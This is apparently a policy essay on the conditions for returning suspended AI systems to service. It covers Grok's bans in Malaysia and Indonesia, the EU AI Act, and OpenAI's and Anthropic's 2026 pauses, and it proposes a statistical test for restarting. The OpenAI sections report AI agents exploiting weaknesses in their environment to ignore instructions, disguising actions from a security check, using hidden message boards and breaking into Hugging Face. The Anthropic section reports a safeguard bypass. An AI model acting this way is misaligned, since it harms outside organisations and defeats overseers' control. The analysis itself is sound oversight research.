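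Malaysia had tried to get changes first. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards and effective control of content. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report harmful images. Bernama, the national news agency, reported that the MCMC found this insufficient because it did not address the risks from the tool's design. The objection is a good one, because users can report an image only after somebody has made it, and the person in it may never find out.

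The MCMC said it would keep Grok blocked until "effective safeguards are implemented", particularly against content involving women and children. It made its dealings with the companies conditional on "demonstrable compliance" with Malaysian law (Bernama (2026)).

### Back on a confirmation and a letter

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after twelve days. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator, the MCMC, as saying that X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place. The MCMC said it had considered X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and promised continuous monitoring. It accepted X's statement as demonstrable compliance and mentioned no test of its own. The Sun Malaysia noted that the regulator did not specify the measures, so nobody outside could check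 them.

Indonesia let Grok return on 1 February, three weeks after becoming the first country to block the chatbot, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had sent the minister a written commitment in which it claimed to have strengthened technical protections, restricted access to certain features, tightened its policies and set up an incident-response procedure. Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" (ANTARA). He said his staff would verify and continuously test all of these measures and could cut off the service again, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*.

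Indonesia's terms were better than Malaysia's because they named the kinds of measures X had promised and committed the ministry to testing them. But the ministry planned to do the testing after Grok returned, so until it had results, Indonesians were relying on X's word, much as Malaysians were.

### What a promise is worth

A company's promise is weak evidence that the harm won't recur, because a company with a faulty safeguard would usually make the same promise. Suppose a regulator thinks a new safeguard is 60% likely to work. A company whose safeguard works will certainly say that it does. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that a company whose safeguard fails would say it works, through optimism or dishonesty. The company's assurance should then raise the regulator's confidence only from 60% to about 65%.

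Testing Grok would have been unusually easy because it produced the harmful images on request, so a tester could ask for one hundreds of times in a day. Crashes like Cruise's are so rare that a few weeks of driving without one don't prove much. If a safeguard on Grok still let through one request in 50, the chance that it would block 200 requests in a row is about 2%. A regulator with a handful of staff could have run that test in an afternoon and learned more from it than from meetings with X.

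A safeguard that let through one request in 1,000 would still pass such a test about four times in five, and would then produce around a thousand images from a million requests. Users also learn to reword their requests, so a filter that works at first may fail within a couple of months. In many countries, testers cannot lawfully try to produce sexual images of children. They can use photographs of consenting adults, but a good result for adults is only indirect evidence about children. These limits are reasons to test repeatedly and with varied wording, and to ask the company for its records of refused and completed requests.

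Returning a service to use on promises has some advantages. It is quick, and a written commitment gives the regulator something definite to enforce. A website or chatbot can also be taken offline again within hours, whereas Niigata cannot move a reactor that turns out to be badly run. If the harm is small and people notice it at once, returning the service early and watching it closely may be the better course.

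Sexualised images do not fit that description well. A woman may not know that an image of her exists until a colleague has seen it, and blocking Grok a second time would not remove the copies. The regulator's power to reverse its decision does little for her, though it protects others from later harm. For harms of this kind, a regulator should test the system before allowing it back, which would have delayed Grok's return by a few days.

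A partial return could have shortened the wait. Most chatbot users want text, so a regulator could let the service resume without the feature that edits photographs of people, then allow that feature once it passes a test.

### The people in the pictures

Most of the people harmed were probably not Grok users. Reports of Malaysia's decision list only the ministry, the MCMC and X as participants in the meeting before Grok's return. The MCMC had urged the public to report harmful content to it, and to the police if necessary. So the people depicted could complain, but none of the published terms of return gave them a say in whether X had done enough.

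They could have given the regulators evidence about how long X took to remove an image, whether copies reappeared and whether the reporting tool that X had emphasised in its replies worked. They also had interests that the question of access did not cover, such as getting the images taken down and finding out who had made them. Conditions for a return could have included a deadline for removing existing images, which X could meet whether or not its new safeguards worked.

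National blocks protect such people only partly. Malaysia could stop users in Malaysia from reaching Grok, but someone in another country could still upload a photograph of a Malaysian woman and post the result. A safeguard built into the system would protect her wherever the user was. Regulators therefore have reason to agree on one test and share the results, because they all depend on the same repair.

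### Britain and the EU investigate without a block

On 7 January 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, said it had contacted X and xAI to ask what they were doing to comply with the law (*Statement in response to Grok AI on X*, 2026). Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it.

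The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia kept Grok off until their governments were satisfied, whereas Britain and the EU left it available while officials investigated whether the law had been broken. The European approach is more likely to establish what happened, but it takes much longer, and people at risk have to rely on the company's own fix in the meantime. A regulator could combine the two by restricting the dangerous feature at once and continuing to investigate after the feature returns. Ofcom kept its investigation open when X announced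 its changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires after an incident

The EU AI Act has no procedure for deciding on a return, but several of its articles bear on one. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
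- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The injury to the woman who lost her feet would clearly come within the first. The sexualised images might come within the third, because they involve privacy and dignity.

The main duties after an incident fall on providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes systems for emergency patient triage and so probably the night telephone line. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the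 system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule is valuable whenever a system might return to use, because a developer that hurriedly retrains a faulty model may destroy the best evidence of what was wrong with it.

Article 79 covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

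Article 93 lets the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run, to comply with their duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is close to what Indonesia did with X's letter, except that a provider can be fined for breaking a binding commitment under the Act.

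Not all of this applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties include Article 20, and Article 73 has little practical effect until then because it also covers only high-risk systems. The definition of a serious incident already applies, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must now report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026.

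For now, though, an authority using Article 79 has few rules to enforce, because most of the Act's safety requirements have been postponed. The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which will give authorities a stronger legal basis for acting against a system like Grok.

### No test for return

None of these articles specifies how sure an authority must be that a repair works before a system returns to use. Articles 20 and 79 are meant to bring systems into compliance, as the Garante's conditions were. Article 82 comes closest to a test of whether the harm could recur. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and it requires the company to ensure that such a system "no longer presents that risk". Read literally, this is impossible, because no triage system will ever be free of risk. Authorities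 will have to decide how much risk they can accept, and their answers could differ between countries.

The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, explains what counts as an incident and how to report one. It does not change how the Act handles the decision to return a system to use. The standard EN 18286 covers the quality management that providers of high-risk systems must have, including procedures for incidents and corrective action. An audit against such a standard can establish that a company has a procedure for repairing faults, but not that a particular repair succeeded.

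American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state requires a developer to withdraw the model or to get permission before returning it to use. California's definition of an incident covers events such as injuries from stolen models or from a loss of control, so neither the missed sepsis nor Grok's images would normally count.

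California law offers one indirect route to a test for return. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents. If a framework set out what the developer must prove before restarting a model, the developer would be legally bound by that test, though the law does not require a framework to include one.

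## Frontier models paused and restarted in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused several of its own models and experiments over safety, and each time it decided for itself when to resume. Most of this work was internal and involved unreleased models, so the people most at risk were outsiders whose computer systems the models might break into. Anthropic, another American developer, withdrew a model already on sale because of a US government order, and brought it back once the government lifted the order.

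### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting some staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published them on GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised what it was doing to evade an automated security check.

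OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures, which its existing tests had not caught. Its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so it also trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that looked at whole sessions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor could pause a session, but the user then decided whether to let it continue. This is a poor arrangement when the danger is to somebody else, because the user wants the task finished.

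Tests built from real failures have an advantage over tests invented in advance because they use situations the model actually meets. OpenAI found that when a model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in use. But once a developer has trained a model to pass such tests, a pass is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The developer can partly correct for this by keeping some past failures out of training and using them only for the final check.

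To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than were caught the first time, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. In a footnote, OpenAI cautioned that a replay might not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct each environment perfectly.

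There is some reason to doubt the "low-severity" label. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated that case by its result, the low rating reflects luck. A forecast of future harm should rate an action by what it could have done, because a similar command might succeed next time.

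OpenAI's account attributes the decision only to "we" and doesn't state how many misses would have been too many. No outsider took part in the decision. These gaps matter less than they would for a public release, because few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw that access again at once. The company also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. That resembles the 18 months of monitored work that helped Dr Cohen, but a colleague checked Cohen's records, while OpenAI checked its own.

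### Evaluations resumed after an outage

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, it found evidence that its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. It ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents could fetch software packages through a shared server. The technical report that OpenAI published in August sets out what followed:

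| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on the server during training, then used it to reach the internet | One team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Opened a security incident, closed the known routes and rebuilt the server |
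| 7 July | | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |

The evaluations resumed under the decision of 7 July, two days after OpenAI had opened a security incident. In those two days, staff found and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator control, reported it to the server software's maker, and removed a shared password from new jobs. These repairs might have been enough if a human intruder had got in once by that route.

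But the agents had already exploited at least two separate flaws in the server within about a month, which was good reason to expect them to look for a third. On 6 July, before the cyber evaluations resumed, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Early on 8 July, another attempt succeeded.

### What the first review missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that when the evaluations resumed, the company did not yet understand the implications of the message board and the internet access. One team had observed both in late May, and in June responders had found agents exchanging messages through the server. But the leaders handling the July incident did not know the board existed or realise how much the communication mattered. Rebuilding the server accidentally erased the board.

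OpenAI later worked out more of the cause. The model behind most of the break-in was an internal research model trained to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe its surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common. The model had also been trained while the first message board was active. Rebuilding the server could not remove habits the model had already learned.

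The test itself added to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for answers on the internet. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks before restarting, or given the agents a way to report that a task seemed impossible.

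Requiring developers to find the cause before every restart would be too strict. OpenAI needed weeks and a review of millions of recorded runs to explain its agents' behaviour, and some AI failures may never be fully explained. Restarting without a diagnosis can be reasonable if the safeguards would hold whatever the cause. On 7 July, however, the main barrier between the agents and the internet was a rebuilt version of the server they had just taken over. The FAA had relied on a similarly doubtful safeguard when it left the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the server from that environment.

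The formula for weighing errors also suggests that the restart was too early. Delaying it unnecessarily would have lost OpenAI some time and test results. Even if a break-in at another company is only 50 times as bad as that, OpenAI should have resumed only if it was more than 98% sure that the agents could not get out. Nobody who knew about all the events of May, June and July could have been that sure. The people who decided to restart did not know about all of them, which is a reason to require whoever approves a restart to collect earlier warnings first.

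### Who could speak for Hugging Face

Hugging Face could not object to the restart because it did not know the evaluations existed. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI told it four days later. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then met OpenAI executives. He asked them for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and to release details of the attack so that others in the industry could study it.

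OpenAI published a long technical report. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by a safety committee of its board. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved. Being able to examine what had gone wrong did not in itself give these outsiders a say in when the work resumed.

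OpenAI also changed its rules for alarms. Previously, on-call staff could let a suspicious run continue unless they thought it necessary to stop it. Under the new procedure, they are expected to pause the activity if the most serious kind of alert goes off and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This would probably have led to a different decision on 27 June. The company promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart, but did not say who that would be.

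OpenAI offered test results in support of its repairs. It built an evaluation from the incident and found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. This is encouraging for customers, but the break-in happened in an evaluation that deliberately ran without those protections. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. No such monitors were running on the evaluations at the time. OpenAI had also tuned its monitoring to this behaviour during the investigation, which made it easier to recognise than a new kind of misconduct would be.

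### Conditions for resuming research

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped far more than ExploitGym. On 25 July it ended all use of the research model most responsible for the break-in. It had already paused experiments in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, was the stage at which the research model had learned to get round restrictions.

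To resume, an experiment had to meet new requirements:

- Code written by a model had to run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- Higher-risk work had to stay off the internet even if one part of the system failed.
- Monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a set level of capability used tools.

The strictest rules applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have what it calls "Critical" hacking ability. A significant number of Astra experiments stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments, and it moved safety research first. That order was sensible, because research on controlling the model benefits the people the model puts at risk. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

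OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones, and the run was still on hold on 26 August. It wanted to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended, but it did not publish what results would be good enough. An outsider could in principle check whether an experiment was properly isolated, but not whether OpenAI had "more evidence", because almost any successful test would count.

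It is also unclear which problem the August pause was meant to solve. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The other reason was Astra's ability. If OpenAI paused because of the break-in, it should have had to show that it had dealt with the causes before resuming. If it paused because of Astra, it needed to show something harder, that its safeguards could contain a more capable model than the one that had escaped.

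OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Under the policy, OpenAI judges what is sufficient. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but a test worded this loosely would be hard to enforce.

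Developers have a case for making such decisions themselves, because they know their systems best and can stop an experiment within minutes. No regulator could approve each of the many experiments that OpenAI was sorting through in August. But developers' leaders also feel pressure to move quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and prepare for similar progress elsewhere. OpenAI loses money and time when it pauses, while much of the harm from restarting too soon would fall on companies like Hugging Face.

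Developers can also reach opposite conclusions, with no common test to decide between them. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have been right, but Axios also reported that every major AI developer had recently disclosed cyber incidents. The government had no formal part in OpenAI's decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

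### The restart of 1 October

In September another research model briefly got onto the internet, this time because of a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. However, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that account, the pause began about 20 September, and the incident more likely happened around then too, unless OpenAI waited more than two weeks to act.

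To test its defences during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, barred internet access during frontier training and improved its systems for monitoring and stopping agents. It then resumed training and internal use of its frontier models.

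This was much better evidence than OpenAI had on 7 July, when it had closed the known routes but had not organised a search for new ones. Outsiders also benefited, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released corrected versions.

In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be difficult ways to get online, or ways that the monitors would notice. Difficulty alone was not much protection in July, when agents spent days combining difficult steps, and monitoring helps only if somebody stops the agents in time.

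Finding many flaws is good for security but does not show how many are left. OpenAI could estimate the number left by comparing two independent searches. Suppose two teams each find ten flaws. Ten times ten, divided by the number of flaws both teams found, is a rough estimate of the total. If they share eight, the total is about 12 or 13, and they have found 12 of them. If they share only two, the total is about 50, and some 32 are undiscovered. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams of agents running on the same model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a large overlap between them would be less reassuring.

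OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions, and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By then OpenAI had reviewed past runs, identified unauthorised activity involving its agents, and told more than 100 organisations about it. The news reports give no further detail about the notices and don't mention any organisation having a say in the restart. The public announcement came three weeks late, so nobody outside the company could respond in time.

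These organisations had information that OpenAI needed. One might have found traces of the agents in its systems that OpenAI's records had missed, or might still have been changing its passwords when training resumed. OpenAI could have told them that it planned to restart, summarised the repairs and given them a few days to report anything that contradicted its account. Training had already been paused for 11 days, so a short consultation would not have added much delay. Giving each organisation a veto would be excessive, especially if an agent had only tried a password that didn't work.

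### Claude Fable 5: suspended under a government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both, barring access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone, although nobody had reported an injury.

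This section relies on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) for the government's reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned of these findings.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from other developers, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its view, the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution, and not the more dangerous hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

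This is a strong argument that a suspension would prevent little harm. If an attacker can get the same help from a dozen other models, withdrawing one barely slows the attacker and deprives honest users of a useful tool. But it is risky as a general rule, because every developer could defend a weak safeguard by pointing to somebody else's, and the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Anthropic had also run the comparison itself, on the examples in Amazon's report, and further attempts with the same technique might have produced something worse.

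Despite its objections, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 got through, and each attempt was independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and is little evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

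Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to tell whether the government lifted its order because the new classifier had removed a danger or because officials had come to think the danger was smaller.

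On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In its account, Anthropic mentions no test that it had to pass. Without such a test, another developer in the same position would not know whether it had to stop a particular technique, show that its model was no more dangerous than its rivals' or simply satisfy the officials in charge.

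Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such findings. It proposed scoring each technique for bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were helping to draft the system. A government could also use these scores to decide when a model can return, lifting its order once the score fell below a published level. But companies that sell AI models would benefit from a lenient scale, so somebody else should choose that level.

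Because the government was involved, someone other than the developer tested the repair and decided on the return. The public still learned less about the reasons for this decision than about the reasons for some of OpenAI's. Amazon, which had found the problem, helped review it. Ordinary users had no comparable role, though they lost access for 19 days, and after the return the new classifier blocked more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 passed these requests to an older model, so programmers could usually still get an answer, but someone checking their own software for flaws might get a worse one.

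### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before starting a frontier training run. California now requires one before a driverless car carries the public, when the company has a finished car to test. A developer about to start training has no finished model to test, so its safety case has to rest on evidence from smaller models, the strength of the restrictions around the new one, and the ability of staff to notice trouble and stop the run.

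*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, which is too narrow to cover training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and development includes training. The events of May 2026 support this wider definition, because the agents first reached the internet during training runs for models that OpenAI did not intend to release.

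A safety case could have made the warning in May harder to overlook. If it had stated that agents in these runs could not reach the internet or communicate with one another, the team that saw them doing both would have disproved two of its main claims. If the rules had also required OpenAI to stop any run whose safety case had failed, the observation would have gone to someone with the power to stop the run. The safety case could also have guided the restart in July, when blocking one flaw would not have restored either claim.

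A fully documented safety case can still be unsound. A developer can leave out an inconvenient test, or state a claim so vaguely that nothing could disprove it. It may also assume that the next model will behave like the smaller ones. Someone who did not write the safety case should therefore look for flaws in it, with access to the raw test results as well as the developer's summary.

OpenAI has adopted a narrower check for Astra. According to its statement on AI policy, the model must pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before the company expands its use internally. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop work that would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Under its current policy, OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a risk was unacceptable, and they could reject the advice of the company's safety group.

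## A two-stage procedure for AI systems where victims, users and developers differ

Like the EU AI Act, other laws and policies on AI lack a test for returning a system to use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Perez proposes that an emergency order to stop an AI system should set out the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the system meets them.

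The procedure below supplies such conditions. Steps taken from published proposals appear with their sources. The other steps are new, and all the figures for the night telephone line are invented.

### What is under review

The developer of the night line might claim that it has retrained the model since the accident, so the old system no longer exists and the suspension has lapsed. That depends on what counts as the system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for authorising AI systems, defines it as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a proposal for licensing AI systems, has a similar list that includes the human role and the intended use. Both definitions cover more than the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is sensible, because the same weights can be safe when a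 nurse checks long calls and dangerous when nobody does.

However, if any change to the items on these lists counted as making a new system, a developer could escape a suspension by rewriting a prompt. The board should therefore decide separately whether the suspension still applies and whether the old evidence of safety does. The suspension should continue through every change of name, version or weights until someone shows that the fault has gone. The old evidence of safety should count only if the change could not have affected it. The rules are deliberately different, because otherwise a developer could use a change to escape its bad record while still relying on its good test results.

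Srivastava's method for tracking evidence gives each item an expiry date and records the configuration it came from and what it depends on, so a change cancels only the evidence it affects. A new speech recogniser on the night line would cancel the test calls but not a check that the hospital keeps its recordings. Retraining can alter a model's answers to anything, so it would cancel every test of those answers, but not a test of a separate timer that passes calls longer than ten minutes to a nurse. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the method in practice.

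Retraining can also bring the old fault back. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) warns that the outputs of failed AI systems stay in an organisation's records and distort later decisions. If the faulty line recorded callers with sepsis as needing only rest, a model trained on those records could learn to make the same mistake.

### When several parties contributed

Suppose the developer's update made the system lose track of early symptoms, the hospital group had removed the nurse who checked long calls, and the woman hung up before the system had finished its questions. A court awarding compensation might divide the blame among them in percentages that total 100%. The recurrence finding needs an estimate of how many such injuries each party could prevent, and these shares can total more than 100%. For example, the developer might be able to prevent 90% of the injuries by repairing the software,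 and the hospital group might also be able to prevent 90% by restoring the nurse. Doing both would prevent 99%, provided the nurse is just as good at catching the errors that remain after the repair.

For each contribution to the harm, the board should ask whether the harm would have happened without it, who controls it now and what has changed. The board does not have to decide who was most to blame, and it can require both the repair and the nurse without finding anyone at fault. Family courts, by contrast, need proof before they treat a parent as dangerous.

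The caller's part in the harm should not count as an excuse. Sick people get confused and hang up, and a system that is safe only for callers who behave as expected will fail again. Users who set out to do harm, as some of Grok's did, deserve blame, but others will try the same thing, so the forecast of further harm still depends on the safeguards. Srivastava distinguishes misuse, technical failure, and harm that a system causes while working as intended. A repair that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

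An investigator could find out who was supposed to do what by using a table from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues' *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). It lists the responsibilities of leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities at each stage of a system's life, with interview questions for each group. This could reveal a check that nobody made because everybody thought somebody else was making it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed the table to improve systems generally and have tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, so accident investigation would be a new use.

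Each condition for return should fall on the party that can carry it out, but the law does not always ensure this. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system replaces the original developer as its legal provider. Perez points out that the original developer may still be running the model, so the duty to act can pass to a company less able to stop the model. A hospital group that had adapted the night line could confirm that the nurse was back, but it would need the developer's records to show that the model was repaired.

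### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the night line seriously harmed one caller in 200,000 before its withdrawal. The developer now reports 60,000 test calls, like those on an ordinary night, without one failure of the kind that causes serious harm. This is weak evidence that the line is now safer.

If the true failure rate is p per call, the chance of n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean calls, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is:

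p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60,000 clean calls, the limit is 1 in 20,000, ten times the rate that led to the withdrawal. An unrepaired system would pass the same test 74% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired system is better than the old one, the developer would need 600,000 clean calls, which would take more than eight years at 200 calls a night.

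Testing the suspected cause is much more efficient. Investigators might find that the harm arises only when a caller mentions a warning sign early in a long call, which happens once in 1,000 calls. The old system must then have failed in one of every 200 such calls. If the developer stages 6,000 of them without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 for such calls and 1 in 2,000,000 for all calls. An unrepaired system would have failed about 30 times. The developer has obtained a limit a hundred times lower with a tenth as many test calls.

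That limit applies only to this cause. The board can learn little from the 6,000 calls about callers with strong accents, or about any new fault the repair introduced. The limit also depends on how common the dangerous calls are. If they happen five times as often as investigators thought, the limit rises to 1 in 400,000.

The diagnosis may also be wrong. If the board is 90% sure of it, and the old rate would continue if it is wrong, the overall risk is about 0.9 × 1 in 2,000,000 plus 0.1 × 1 in 200,000, or roughly 1 in 1,050,000. More than half of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the diagnosis is wrong. The developer would learn more by checking the diagnosis than by staging another 6,000 calls.

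The board should decide what counts as a failure before the tests begin. Srivastava divides the expected loss from a failure into three factors: the chance of the failure, the chance that it harms someone, and how severe the harm is. Actors on test calls cannot come to harm, so the calls measure only the first factor. If one wrong answer in ten leads to a serious injury, 60,000 calls without a wrong answer would support an upper limit of 1 serious injury in 200,000 calls, instead of 1 in 20,000. Counting every wrong answer therefore gives a lower limit from the same number of calls. But the developer would need evidence for the one-in-ten figure, such as hospital records of callers whom the line wrongly told to stay at home.

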